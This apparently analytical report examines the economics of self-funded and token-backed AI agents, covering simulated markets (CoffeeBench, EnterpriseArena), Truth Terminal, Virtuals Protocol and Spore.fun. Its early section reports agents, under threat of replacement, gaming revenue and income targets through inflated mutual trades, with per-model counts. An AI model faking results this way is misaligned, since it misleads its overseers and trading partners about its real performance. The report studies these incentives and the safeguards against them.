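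Net income in CoffeeBench excludes the cost of model calls, which the researchers list separately. If the simulated dollars were real, every model that made a profit could have paid for its calls at least 35 times over. At Andon Market, by contrast, sales don't cover the calls. In CoffeeBench, an agent can send the market at most 20 commands a day, and customers buy according to a formula the researchers chose.

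The researchers then gave both roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue within 30 days and told them they would be replaced if they missed it. GPT-6 Astra, as one roaster, proposed that the two swap their starting stock. Each would sell the other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 33 times the most consumers would pay, with payment due in 90 days. Each could then record $30,000 of revenue without selling anything to a real customer.

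In another experiment, the target was $8,000 of net income. Two Astra agents each sold the other a kilogram of coffee for $12,000. Each recorded the sale as profit and listed the kilogram it had bought as an asset worth $12,000. The researchers repeated this experiment with a rule that wrote unsold stock down to its market value at the end. The table gives the number of runs, out of three, with trades at inflated prices.

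| Model running the other roaster | Revenue target | Income target, stock kept at cost | Income target, stock revalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three runs are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the accounting rule, the choice of partner and the instructions clearly mattered. The agents made no trades at inflated prices when their only goal was to maximise net income over 90 days. Adding one sentence that forbade fraud or warned of an audit also stopped these trades.

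A self-funded agent would have gained nothing from these swaps, because neither firm received any cash before the run ended. A wallet balance is therefore harder to fake than revenue or accounting profit. Inflated sales could still help an agent if it showed them to a lender or an investor.

### Eleven years without running out of cash

Bankruptcy was unlikely in CoffeeBench, where a roaster that did nothing lost only $2,806 of its $7,000. Survival is much harder in EnterpriseArena, a simulation from *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026). An agent manages the finances of a consumer lending company for 132 months, starting with $15 million in cash. Each month it can close the books to get an accurate picture of the company, try to raise money by borrowing or selling shares, or do nothing. The money takes one to six months to arrive. If cash falls below zero, the run ends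 with a score of zero.

Only 16 percent of runs by 11 models lasted all 132 months. Two experienced finance professionals both kept the company running. They closed the books almost every month and built up a large reserve before the economy worsened. Most of the models' failures came after that, between months 40 and 60. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99 percent of its months, and none of its companies survived. The small model Qwen3.5-9B survived in 80 percent of its runs, compared with 20 percent for a much larger model from the same family, but each had only about five runs. All the models date from early 2026 or before.

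The agent in EnterpriseArena can't change the company's products or prices, so survival depends on raising outside money in time. Llama-3.3-70B never raised any, and its companies lasted an average of 38 months. An agent that had only its own funds and no way to raise more would have failed in the same way, however well it understood the market.

### Can an agent live on real work?

Qu and colleagues based their doubts partly on the 2025 Remote Labor Index, in which the best agents completed about 2.5 percent of the freelance projects. Models have since improved so much that the score is now mainly of historical interest.

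The completion rate also leaves out what each attempt cost. If clients accept a share q of the agent's attempts and each attempt costs c, the agent breaks even at a fee of

F = c / q

At a 2.5 percent success rate, the fee has to be 40 times the cost of an attempt for the agent to break even. That is possible, since an attempt might use $5 of model calls and a freelance project might pay $200. But for each client who pays, 39 others would have to open and reject bad work. The agent doesn't pay for their time, so its break-even condition leaves out most of the harm. Bad reviews would probably end the business, unless the agent could keep returning under a new name.

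The live projects provide better evidence, most of it negative. The OpenLife agent sami earned perhaps 3 to 5 percent of what it spent, and Andon Market's sales don't cover its model calls. Anthropic's office shop came closest to success, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the shop's profit figures include model calls, and it supplied the premises, the customers and people to fix mistakes.

### How a self-funded agent differs from a firm

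Economists' arguments about selection assume that competitors resemble firms. The table compares an ordinary firm with an agent whose deployer has given up control of its wallet.

| | Firm | Self-funded agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs | Mostly wages, rent and materials | Mostly model calls, servers and tools |
| No cash left | Can reorganise, or creditors divide what remains | Stops |
| Credit | Lenders and suppliers can sue | Lenders have little to rely on |
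| Owners | Can add money or close the business | Can add money but can't withdraw it |
| Staff | Can refuse or report an order | Has none, though a model may refuse |
| Identity | A registered name | Wallet addresses that cost nothing |
| Copying | Slow and imperfect | Exact, apart from the money |
| Payouts | Owners usually expect them | Optional |

A self-funded agent pays for its own reasoning, which favours thinking less. The token market showed how far agents can cut their reasoning when errors cost them nothing, but thinking less can be a poor strategy when mistakes lose money. In CoffeeBench, six of the eight models earned less at their lowest reasoning setting, and two cost more to run.

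Stopping agents as soon as their balance reaches zero puts those that wait for payment at a disadvantage. Suppose an agent with running costs of $32 a day has $50 and is owed $500, payable in 30 days. It has $550 counting the invoice, but it stops on the second day. A firm in this position could borrow against the invoice, delay its own bills or ask a court for time to reorganise. The rule favours agents that keep large reserves and take small jobs paid in advance. EnterpriseArena supports the claim about reserves, but nobody has tested whether the rule favours quick payment. An agent close to zero also has little to lose from a gamble and, unlike a failing firm, has no creditors watching it.

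Credit lets a firm spend money this year to earn it next year. Luna has some access to credit. The Bloomberg summary mentions that Luna applied for it, and an essay in Luna's voice, *On Running a Real Business*, mentions consignment deals, in which a supplier waits for payment until the shop has sold the goods. But suppliers know that a company stands behind Luna. Crypto lending services don't ask for a name, but they usually demand collateral worth more than the loan, so they don't help an agent that is short of money. Without credit, selection favours work that pays at once over work that takes months to pay off, even if the slower work is more valuable.

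An owner can protect an unprofitable agent, as Anthropic did with Claudius, or close a profitable one that causes trouble. The agent's survival then depends on the owner's preferences as well as on profit. Those preferences may be good or bad, but they can cover traits that the market doesn't price and that the agent's balance therefore doesn't reflect. The owner's influence ends once the deployer gives up control. The shops provide good evidence that owners rescue agents that lose money, but no evidence that an owner would close a harmful agent that was making a lot of it.

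Human staff are another check on what an agent does, as the onion contract showed. When an agent buys services only from other software, only its own model or its trading partners can object. Claude Sonnet 5.5 objected in CoffeeBench, and no inflated trade went through in any of its nine runs. But there were only two roasters, so neither had another rival to ask. In a larger market, an agent looking for a dishonest partner could ask several, and selection would favour pairs that agreed to inflated trades, as long as those trades were profitable.

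Customers who are cheated by a firm can avoid its name and sue it at its address. Limited liability already weakens this threat for the firm's owners, and the threat is weaker still for an agent that can move to a new wallet. This favours taking the money and disappearing over building up regular customers. There is little direct evidence of this yet, but the OpenLife agents moved towards fewer and closer relationships, though their income didn't depend on doing so.

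Copying an agent's files is easy, so selection depends on who decides to copy them and why. Anthropic opened shops in New York and London because employees there felt left out, even though Claudius still couldn't reliably make a profit on its most popular products. The company was selecting for popularity with staff, and it paid for the copies. A self-funded agent would have to pay each copy's deposit itself, so copying would depend more on wealth, whether that came from good work or a large first deposit.

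Payouts to an owner strengthen that tie. An agent that pays nothing to an owner grows faster, as with the trading agents, and can afford more copies of itself. Neither the office shop nor Andon Market has had to choose between paying its owner and expanding, because the owner was still funding both shops.

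## Agents backed by donors and token buyers: Truth Terminal and Virtuals Protocol

Anthropic and Andon Labs covered their shops' losses because they wanted to see how the agents behaved. Other agents get their money from strangers. A donor may like what an agent writes, while someone who buys a token linked to it usually hopes the price will rise. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X, became rich in 2024 through a donation and a token. Virtuals Protocol, a blockchain platform, lets anyone sell a token linked to an agent.

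### A grant and someone else's token

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, released Truth Terminal in spring 2024. It runs on a version of Meta's Llama model that he trained further. According to the crypto news site Blockworks, the bot grew out of his Infinite Backrooms project, in which two AI models talk to each other endlessly about existence. It posted crude jokes and preached a mock religion based on an obscene internet picture.

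In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began chatting with the bot. It wrote that it could use money for its own processor and a gift to its creator, and it posted a bitcoin address. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin, enough to cover the running costs of the $32-a-day freelance agent in the first section for more than four years. The money was a grant, since he received no share of anything in return. In a statement that DL News quotes, he called it an "unconditional research grant" to the bot and Ayrey. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) and *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) incorrectly call it an investment.

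On 10 October someone launched a token called GOAT, after the bot's mock religion, on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a token. Truth Terminal endorsed it. GOAT's market capitalisation (price times number of tokens) soon reached $450 million, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*. Hu and Rong write that the bot issued the token itself, but Coinlive reports a 13 October post in which Ayrey said the bot had promoted GOAT, not launched it. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* makes the same correction. Andreessen said that he owned no GOAT and had nothing to do with it.

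People who bought GOAT paid its sellers rather than the bot. The bot became rich because its wallet already held some of the tokens. According to IQ.wiki, the wallet's holdings were worth more than $832,000, including 1.93 million GOAT, when the token's market capitalisation had passed $400 million.

Later figures are hard to reconcile. Index.vn, a weak source, reports that the wallet had grown to $40 million within about six months of the grant. Yu and colleagues list only $17,485 under the bot's management on 30 November 2025. The two figures may cover different wallets, and neither is a reliable estimate of the bot's wealth. In data up to the end of February 2026, Yu and colleagues found that the bot's treasury had lost money overall. Holders of its token had gained $24.1 million in total, although the median holder had lost one cent.

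### Who controls the bot's money

Ayrey confirmed in July 2024 that he had created the bot's bitcoin wallet. He later wrote, in a post that IQ.wiki quotes, that he managed its wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity, mentioning a trust. Protos reports that he admitted the bot is only semi-autonomous and often relies on human discretion. It is unclear from these statements which posts or payments he approves, but whoever holds the wallet's key can refuse any payment.

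A trustee legally owns a trust's assets and must use them for the people or purposes that the trust's founder chose. A trustee could therefore have a duty to spend money on keeping the bot running, even though the bot owned none of it. It is unclear whether Ayrey completed the transfer or who legally owns the assets in 2026, but Truth Terminal shows that an agent can attract a fortune without controlling it.

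### How an agent gets a token on Virtuals

Virtuals offers agents a wallet, computing and a marketplace for their services. Issuing a token is optional. Coin Bureau's *Virtuals Protocol Review 2026* (2026) checked the fees against the platform's documentation on 7 October 2026. The standard route works as follows.

1. The creator sets up the agent's wallet. According to Virtuals Protocol's *EconomyOS integration guide*, the creator fully owns and controls it. A separate signing key on the agent's machine lets the agent make payments without asking each time, and the creator can revoke that key.
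2. The creator issues a token. The documentation's example shows a fee of 100 VIRTUAL, the platform's own token.
3. People buy and sell the agent token through a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy and lowers it as they sell.
4. When the curve holds 42,000 VIRTUAL, the token "graduates". Trading moves to Uniswap, an exchange that runs as blockchain code, and the platform locks the pool of tokens there for ten years.
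5. Each trade costs 1 percent. The creator normally receives 70 percent of this fee and Virtuals' treasury the rest.

A creator can also turn on an extra tax that starts at 99 percent and falls to 1 percent. It discourages programs that buy a new token within seconds of its launch and resell it at a higher price.

An example with invented starting amounts shows how a bonding curve works. Suppose the curve starts with 6,000 VIRTUAL and one billion agent tokens, and keeps the product of the two amounts constant, as Uniswap's pools do. If it holds x VIRTUAL and y agent tokens, then

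x × y = k

price = x / y = x² / k

As x rises from 6,000 to 42,000, the price rises by a factor of 49. The first buyer to spend 1,000 VIRTUAL gets 143 million tokens, while the last to spend that amount before graduation gets 3.5 million. At graduation, the first buyer's tokens are worth 42,000 VIRTUAL on paper, but selling them all at once would bring in 21,000 because selling lowers the price.

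The market capitalisation at that point is 294,000 VIRTUAL, although buyers have put in only 36,000. A token's market capitalisation therefore doesn't show how much money an agent has raised, or how much its holders could get by selling.

### What reaches the agent

Some of the money comes from trading. The creator can have the trading fee paid into the agent's wallet, and if the agent receives the full 70 percent, it earns 0.7 percent of all trading in its token. An agent that costs $32 a day to run can then survive on

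$32 / 0.007 ≈ $4,570

of trading a day, without a single customer. Sales count as much as purchases, so a day on which holders rush to get rid of the token can pay the bills as well as a day on which everyone wants it.

Agents can also sell services through the platform's Agent Commerce Protocol. The client puts the payment in escrow, and the agent receives it only if the client or a separate evaluator approves the work. If the evaluator can recognise a bad result, this resembles the payment rules that improved work in the simulated markets. According to Blockworks, 60 percent of the service fees go to the agent's team and 30 percent go towards buying back the agent's token.

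CoinMarketCap's *What Is Virtuals Protocol* describes an earlier design in which users paid the agent's wallet for each request, and the system then used these earnings to buy and destroy agent tokens. Buybacks support the token's price, but money spent on them can't pay for servers, so a popular agent could have supported its token while its own balance shrank.

### How many agents earn anything

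More than 17,000 agents had launched on Virtuals by September 2025, according to Yu and colleagues. The company reported more than 18,000 in February 2026, and LeoDex's *Virtuals Protocol launches four modular token options for founders* gives more than 44,000 projects by mid-2026. The sudden jump suggests that the last figure counts something different. As Coin Bureau points out, these totals don't show how many agents are still active. Even the roughly 2,000 agents that have joined the Agent Commerce Protocol may include some that have stopped or never sold anything.

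Those agents had completed about 2.28 million jobs by 7 October 2026 and earned $4.08 million, or about $1.79 a job. These unaudited figures come from the platform's own tracking site. One agent, Ethy AI, which automates blockchain transactions, did nearly half of the jobs for about 52 cents each. Across 2,000 agents, total earnings average about $2,000 each over at least 18 months, before running costs.

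Trading probably brings in more than services do. In the 30 days to 7 October, Virtuals collected $529,198 in fees and kept $159,883. Most of the remaining $369,000 presumably went to creators as their share of trading fees. Service income averaged at most about $227,000 a month over the protocol's life, though it may have been higher recently. Some of it may depend on subsidies, since Virtuals announced a programme in February 2026 that could pay agents up to $1 million a month.

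### How far token prices follow results

Yu and colleagues compared the peak market capitalisations of ten agents' tokens with the peak value of the assets the agents managed. The ratio was about 118 for ai16z, the largest, and about 10,000 for Axelrod, a trading agent on Virtuals. The paper's text gives Vader AI a ratio above 10,000, but the ratio calculated from its figures is about 5,200. Established blockchain lending and trading services had ratios below 1.

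A high ratio might make sense for an agent that earned a lot with little capital, but by October 2026 Axelrod had reported a total of only about $28,100 from selling services. Its market capitalisation had peaked at $22.7 million in May 2025.

Most of the tokens peaked within a few weeks of one another in late 2024 and early 2025, then fell by an average of 93 percent. If traders had been reacting to each agent's results, the peaks would have been more spread out. Nearly all the agents' assets under management peaked after their token prices did, which suggests that speculation brought in the money.

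The study also covers 925,323 wallets that held the tokens of 11 agents on Solana, another blockchain. It leaves out Virtuals agents because people have to buy VIRTUAL before they can buy any of the platform's agent tokens, which makes buyers' gains hard to attribute. By the end of February 2026, the holders had lost a combined $191.7 million, while the agents' treasuries were up $34.3 million. About 62 percent of the wallets had lost money. Among the wallets that had gained, the top 1 percent made 81 percent of the profits.

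Two of the three researchers work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm. That gives them a reason to describe the losses as signs of an immature market, as they do, but little reason to exaggerate the losses. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, cites a study that also found that AI tokens are mainly speculative.

### What a shareholder has that a token holder lacks

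An agent token carries only the rights that its code and any written agreements provide, whereas a shareholder in an ordinary company has rights that a court can enforce.

| | Shareholder | Agent-token holder |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Dividends, if the directors declare them | None, unless the project provides for it |
| Control | Votes on directors and major changes | Votes only if the project's rules allow them |
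| On closure | A share of what remains after debts | No automatic claim on the agent's wallet |
| Debts | Limited liability | Unsettled for some holders who vote |

If a company with 1,000 shares closes with $100,000 in the bank and $30,000 in debts, its creditors get $30,000 and its shareholders get $70 per share. If an agent on Virtuals shuts down with the same balance and debts, the remaining $70,000 stays in a wallet that the creator owns. The token holders get nothing unless the creator has promised them part of it.

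A shareholder may also go years without dividends, but the company still owns the profits it keeps, and shareholders can replace directors who waste them. This link between profits and investors' returns is missing in the data on ai16z. Its treasury had made large gains by February 2026, but people who had held its token had lost a little on average.

### Loss-makers that keep going

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied a similar problem in state-owned firms under socialism. A firm that lost money could expect the state to rescue it with subsidies, tax relief or loans it would never have to repay. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. Managers who expected a rescue had less reason to cut costs or please customers, and more reason to stay on good terms with officials.

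The budget constraint becomes soft when an agent, or whoever writes its prompt, can expect more money after a loss. OpenLife's basic income of $15 a day softened it this way, and so could one of Virtuals' launch options, which offers stipends of up to $5,000 per 30 days. At the maximum, that is about $167 a day, roughly five times the freelance agent's daily costs of $32. A single gift doesn't soften the constraint, because an agent that spent it and earned nothing would still stop. Andreessen's $50,000 only gave Truth Terminal more time.

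Token holders have their own reason to rescue an agent. If someone's tokens would lose $1,000 in value when the agent stopped, that person would gain by paying its running costs of $32 a day for up to a month, even if it had no prospect of earning anything. The agent then survives because its backers want to avoid losses, and its balance is little evidence of whether anyone finds it useful.

Selection still acts on agents funded by backers, but it favors those that attract more funding. Of two equally useful agents, the one that gets an extra donation lasts longer, and deployers who copy the survivors will copy whatever attracted the donation.

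### Backers who need only a few winners

Backers who spread their money widely may prefer agents that usually fail. Suppose a cautious agent always returns 1.5 times what a backer puts in. A reckless one returns 200 times the money in one case out of 100 and nothing otherwise, for an average of twice the money. Someone who backs 500 reckless agents can expect five winners and has less than a 1 percent chance of having none, so they would choose the reckless agents.

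A deployer with one agent and no other income would probably choose the cautious kind. The backer's choice may still be reasonable if the failures harm nobody else. But customers who paid in advance for work from the 495 failed agents have no claim on the profits of the other five.

*Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) examined 979 agent tokens worth $16 billion in total and found that the top tenth accounted for 91.1 percent of their value. This concentration makes it plausible that backers would fund many agents in the hope of one large winner, but it doesn't show how many do.

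The trading fee adds another reward for volatility. A creator who receives 0.7 percent of every trade earns no fees when the price stays steady because nobody is trading. If a rumour doubles the price and a denial halves it again, the creator earns fees on the trades made during both the rise and the fall.

### Attention as income

Most traders find a new token because someone talks about it. Virtuals Protocol has encouraged trading and promotion in ways that don't depend on whether the agent can do anything useful. In an early launch guide, it advised teams to buy part of the token supply, tell friends and investors, and then announce the agent on X. A later reward scheme pays for trading and online content during the two weeks after a token graduates.

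Truth Terminal shows how quickly people respond to such incentives. The bot suggested to Andreessen that it might one day sell a token only to users who had engaged with it enough on X. According to The Defiant, users then began "farming" interactions, hoping to qualify. Their replies made the bot look more popular, though many came from people who wanted a token that didn't exist yet.

When an agent's income depends on attention, selection favors the ability to attract it, and favors accuracy only to the extent that the audience cares about it. El and Zou trained models on the preferences of simulated audiences, and the models generally became more persuasive and often less truthful. An agent funded by its token's trading fees would face similar pressure without deliberate training if deployers simply reused the prompts that got people trading. The Spore.fun project builds this kind of selection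 into its rules by having agents reproduce when their token's value passes a threshold.

### What backers can contribute

Without backers, many useful agents would never start. An agent that spends $32 a day for three months while building a service needs nearly $2,900 before its first sale, and a self-funded agent can rarely borrow that much.

Backers can also screen projects. The Virtuals team told Yu and colleagues that successful trading agents had founders who gave their real names and knew how to trade. A careful investor can check both in advance. Bankless reports that Virtuals now publishes each launch page 24 hours before trading starts, so that people have time to examine the project.

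After the launch, backers can monitor an agent and stop paying if it does badly. Venture capitalists often release money in stages so that they can do this. Coinspeaker's *Virtuals Protocol Debuts 60-Day Trial for Founders, VIRTUAL Shows Signs of Life* describes a similar option, in which the founder's trading fees stay locked for 60 days and then either go to the founder or help to refund buyers. However, the founder decides whether to continue, whereas a venture capitalist who disliked the results could refuse to pay the next instalment.

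Small holders have little reason to monitor an agent's transactions. In the data that Yu and colleagues collected, 323,320 wallets had held the ai16z token, and the median result was a loss of $3.93. Someone with that little at stake won't read through transaction records, and anyone who does shares the benefit with all the other holders. A single donor with $50,000 at stake has much more reason to read them.

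Public tokens make some monitoring possible. Of the ten projects that Yu and colleagues surveyed, the four that raised money through public tokens were easier to observe than the four that worked through users' private wallets. But blockchain records show only that a wallet made a trade, not whether the agent or a person decided on it.

### When a token price could measure usefulness

A token price would say something about an agent's usefulness if holders received money that depended on satisfied customers. If holders expect to receive D dollars a year indefinitely and want an annual return of r, the tokens are together worth

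P = D / r

At a required return of 20 percent, justifying Axelrod's peak of $22.7 million would have taken payments of about $4.5 million a year. All Virtuals agents together have reported less than that in total since the service began. Expected growth could justify a higher price for the same income, but someone would eventually have to receive that income. If the payment D is zero and will stay zero, the price depends only on what later buyers will pay.

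Some tokens, such as Ethy AI's, work as credit for an agent's services. If customers spend X dollars a year through such a token and each token changes hands v times a year, they need tokens worth only X / v at any moment. If all of Ethy's reported revenue of $572,800 had come in one year, customers had paid it all in tokens, and each token had changed hands ten times, they would have needed about $57,000 worth. Customer demand could support a total token value of that size, and anything above it would depend on speculation or on other benefits to holders.

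Traders would also need reliable revenue figures that exclude subsidies and payments between related agents, and a practical way to bet against a token they thought overpriced. The size of a purchase also affects the price. The first purchase of 1,000 VIRTUAL on the bonding curve above raises the price by 36 percent, whatever the buyer knows about the agent. A researcher could test whether token prices reflect information about agents by checking whether a token's price rises before the agent's repeat customers increase, after removing price movements common to all agent tokens.

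Even then, profitable deception would raise the token's price, just as it raises an agent's balance, unless traders expected customers to leave or someone to penalize the agent.

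## Agents that reproduce when their token rises: Spore.fun

On Virtuals, people decide whether to copy an agent whose token does well. Spore.fun, an experiment that went public on 25 December 2024, automated this decision. Each of its agents issued a token on the Solana blockchain, and software created offspring for any agent whose token reached a valuation of $500,000. Marvin Tong, the founder of the computing company Phala Network, developed the project with his team. The first agent had 13 descendants, and by May 2025 all of them were gone.

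In a 2025 case study of the project, Hu and Rong took up an old problem in artificial life research. In earlier systems such as Tierra and Avida, small programs that copied themselves inside a closed simulated world evolved parasites and other surprising strategies, but stopped producing anything new once they had adapted to their simple environment. Some researchers suspect that evolution would continue in an environment that keeps changing, such as a crypto market full of strangers. Hu and Rong concede that Spore.fun's run was too short to demonstrate this.

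### The life cycle

All the agents used the same language model and the same open-source framework, ElizaOS. Each also had a settings file, which the project called its DNA.

1. A new agent creates a token on Pump.fun and opens an account on X.
2. It pays for its computing out of its treasury, the money it gets from the token. Phala rents it a server with a trusted execution environment, which keeps the operator from reading its keys.
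3. It posts jokes, price announcements and replies to attract buyers.
4. When its token reaches $500,000, the software copies its settings, changes some of them at random and starts offspring with their own wallets and tokens. The settings include how often the agent posts and how its prompts are worded.
5. An agent that misses the threshold within a set time deletes itself, and its remaining money goes into a common fund. Hu and Rong give 14 days as an example.

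An agent therefore needed cash to keep running and a high token valuation to reproduce. It could not spend its token's market capitalisation directly, and selling its own tokens to pay the rent would push down the price it needed to reproduce.

Tong (2024), in *A self-replicating AI, will Spore.fun be the next Alpha?*, argued that an agent that makes money must have strong DNA, so each generation would be stronger than the last. He also warned readers not to invest lightly. His company rented out the servers, so it stood to gain as the agents multiplied, whether or not they improved.

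Token buyers also influenced, to some extent, what offspring inherited. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes votes in which holders of a parent's token chose its offspring's traits and purpose. Variation was therefore partly deliberate, as Penrose said of innovation in firms.

### Thirteen descendants and one survivor

Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts that the original agent wrote between January and April 2025, of which 16,268 were replies. They also traced token launches, prices and payments on the blockchain, and interviewed core developers twice, for an hour each time. The table assumes that each generation was the offspring of the one before.

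| Generation | Agents | Offspring | Offspring per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

*A hybrid marketplace of ideas* reports that each successful parent has two children, which doesn't match the six offspring from two agents or the single offspring in the last generation. Some agents may have reproduced more than once, and some launches may have failed.

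On 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still alive. Its token had a market capitalisation of $1.1 million and its wallet held $114,072. Yet the paper says traders "wiped out" generation 1, which should be this agent.

The most likely explanation is that "generation" has two meanings. The statement comes from a passage about successive versions of the launch procedure, and ChainCatcher's *Phala Network founder* (2024) reports that on 31 December Tong announced a "fourth-generation" model for issuing tokens. Generation 1 would then be the first attempts to launch tokens for offspring, which came after the original agent's own token. But Hu and Rong don't say which launches failed, and in their discussion they treat the event as the loss of a generation of agents, so they may have made a mistake.

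### Speculators at every birth

Hu and Rong list five patterns that the developers had not expected, beginning with the speed of the speculation. Amaral (2024) reports in *3 New Cryptos Launched This Week to Keep an Eye On* that the original agent's token had more than 37,000 transactions a day two days after the public launch. The agent's first two offspring, Adam and Eve, attracted large sums almost as soon as their tokens existed, when buyers had hardly any of the new agents' behaviour to judge. One developer explained that the market was "so hot".

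The second pattern was sniping, the instant buying and reselling of new tokens that Virtuals' optional tax is meant to discourage. The wallets that funded new launches were public, so snipers watched them and bought the first and cheapest tokens in the same block, the group of transactions recorded together on the blockchain. Ordinary buyers then had to pay more, and the market for the new agent's token could collapse when the snipers sold. The engineering company Nethermind has described sniping as a wider problem for agent token launches.

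The developers changed the launch procedure several times. One patch spread the money over seven candidate tokens and kept the one that snipers had affected least. This hurt ordinary buyers who had chosen one of the other six, who complained that the project had announced a swindle in advance. In the next version, the agent launched candidates in several phases, dropped any with suspicious early buying, and published a token's address only when the buyers looked genuine.

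The model that Tong announced for Eve's offspring largely eliminated the open first sale. According to ChainCatcher, 65 percent of the tokens would go to approved contributors in proportion to what they had put in. Another 20 percent would go into a trading pool paired with SPORE, the original agent's token. The new agent would keep 10 percent, and its parent would get 5 percent.

The snipers and the developers responded to each other, and Hu and Rong call these changes an evolutionary arms race. But people wrote the patches and applied them to the agents. No agent acquired its defence through mutation and passed it on because it had survived.

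### Replies that became memories

The third pattern came from the agents' memory. An agent stored every mention, reply and quotation of its posts, and these influenced what it wrote later. People on X found that an agent would start repeating an insult if they repeated it often enough. The trusted execution environment couldn't prevent this because it keeps the machine's operator out of the memory but doesn't block ordinary replies.

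The fourth pattern was a disagreement between Adam and Eve, whose code was identical. A developer proposed letting the community contribute to their offspring's DNA. Adam posted that his line should have "no human-interaction features", while Eve supported the idea. Tong then gave the two lines different rules. Adam's descendants would launch without protection against snipers, in the hope that a few would be very successful even if many failed. Eve's descendants would accept human proposals, limit how much any one person could contribute, and reserve fixed shares of their money for trading and running costs.

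Hu and Rong attribute the split to two weeks of different experiences on social media, but the two agents had been apart for less than a week when their lines got different rules. The original token appeared on 26 December 2024, and Tong announced the new rules for Eve's line five days later. The agents might also have answered differently by chance, even with the same memories. To separate experience from chance, the developers would have had to put the proposal to each agent many times, and to fresh copies with no memories. Instead, they used one public answer from each agent to set the policy for its whole family line.

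Finally, the agents depended on other companies. X limits an account to 2,400 posts a day and forbids duplicate posts and attempts to manipulate trending topics. It requires a verified phone number for accounts that post through its developer interface, and in April 2025 it introduced a policy against inauthentic accounts. An agent that lost its account would lose its main way to attract buyers, even if its program and wallet were untouched. The developers could also stop any agent.

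### Did valuation depend on inherited traits?

Agents on Spore.fun could pass on traits because their offspring received copies of their settings. Selection could act on those settings only if some of them raised an agent's valuation. Hu and Rong don't compare settings across agents or link any setting to a token's price. They analysed posts only from the original agent, so they couldn't test whether offspring resembled their parents.

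They believe that the agents evolved through memory, because it was the only part of them that the outside world could directly change. However, they describe offspring as inheriting the parent's template, and don't report that offspring also inherited the parent's memories. If a child started with an empty memory, it didn't inherit what its parent had learned on X. Adam and Eve's different views did reach their descendants, but only because Tong turned those views into launch rules.

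Those launch rules seriously weaken any comparison between the two lines, because protection from snipers directly affects a young token's price. If Eve's line had outlasted Adam's, the reason might have been the rules rather than anything the agents did.

The state of the market probably mattered even more. According to CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price*, the original token peaked on 1 January 2025 at about $81 million for all one billion tokens. By mid-May it had lost almost 99 percent of that value. Offspring per agent also fell, from three in the second generation to none in the fifth. Tong had predicted that each generation would be stronger, and selection on useful traits should have made that more likely. But Adam and Eve appeared while the original token's price was still rising. If their descendants launched during the long fall that followed, they could have been better agents and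 still failed.

The original agent had another advantage over its descendants. Under the model for Eve's line, each new token would trade against SPORE, which would create some demand for the original token. Its survival is therefore weak evidence that its settings were good.

### A threshold that favours volatility

The $500,000 rule would favour tokens with unstable prices even if every agent were equally good, because a token had to reach the threshold only once and its later price didn't matter.

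Suppose a token starts with a valuation of $100,000, and its price is as likely to gain value as to lose it in the sense that the average change is zero. It has 14 days to rise fivefold. If σ is the standard deviation of its daily change, let s = σ√14 and b = ln 5. The chance that it touches $500,000 in that time is then

P = Φ(−b/s − s/2) + (1/5) Φ(−b/s + s/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The starting valuation is invented, and the formula assumes that the price moves continuously.

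| Typical daily change | Chance of reaching $500,000 | Median valuation after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | less than 0.001% | $93,000 |
| 30% | 6% | $53,000 |
| 50% | 14% | $17,000 |

Agents with the most volatile tokens reproduce most often, though the typical token in this group loses more than four fifths of its value. If a setting such as posting frequency made a token's price more volatile, selection would spread that setting without making agents better at anything else. Tong deliberately made the same kind of high-risk bet in the rules for Adam's line.

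Buyers could also push an agent's market capitalisation over the $500,000 threshold by spending much less than that. On the hypothetical Virtuals curve in the last section, purchases of 36,000 VIRTUAL produced a market capitalisation of 294,000 VIRTUAL. At that ratio, about $61,000 would be enough. People who already held the agent's token might find this worthwhile if they expected news of offspring to attract more buyers.

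### How much the developers intervened

The developers rewrote the launch procedure several times, proposed community DNA and gave the two family lines different rules, although Phala claims that the agents evolved without human intervention. Hu and Rong judge that the patches against sniping were crucial to the survival of later generations, and ask whether agents that need such help are evolving in the wild.

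Selection can still occur when people intervene, because the survivors still pass on their traits. But to measure selection, a researcher needs to know when the conditions changed and to compare agents that lived under the same conditions. Pilgrim and colleagues had fixed rules, repeated runs and a neutral control, whereas Spore.fun had one run with changing rules and no control.

### What so few agents can show

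Spore.fun's single run showed that the full cycle can work with real money. Software issued a token, attracted buyers and started new agents when the price passed a threshold. Strangers also exploited the launches and manipulated an agent's memory. A closed simulation would probably have missed both, because its designers would have had to think of them first.

Fourteen agents are far too few to determine statistically whether any trait helped them reproduce. Suppose seven had some trait and five of those reproduced, compared with one of the seven without it. If the trait had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in ten. A researcher would need about 80 agents to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a trait that doubles the probability of reproducing from 30 to 60 percent. That figure holds only if agents succeed or fail independently, and relatives that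 sell tokens in the same market do not.

Four rounds of copying also leave little time for useful changes to accumulate. The last generation has only one agent, so its ancestry forms a single line whether or not selection had any effect. A better experiment would launch many siblings on the same day under identical rules, vary their settings randomly, and choose half of the parents at random.

### The project by late 2026

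The original agent's token lost value after the study. Mobula recorded a market capitalisation of about $561,000 in mid-2025, just above the threshold for reproduction. By 27 November 2026, six days after the token's all-time low, CoinMarketCap put it at about $61,600. Less than ten cents' worth had been traded in 24 hours. Two days later, Solana Compass' *SPORE (SPORE) Coin Price* listed more than 18,000 holders and about $15,700 available in the trading pools.

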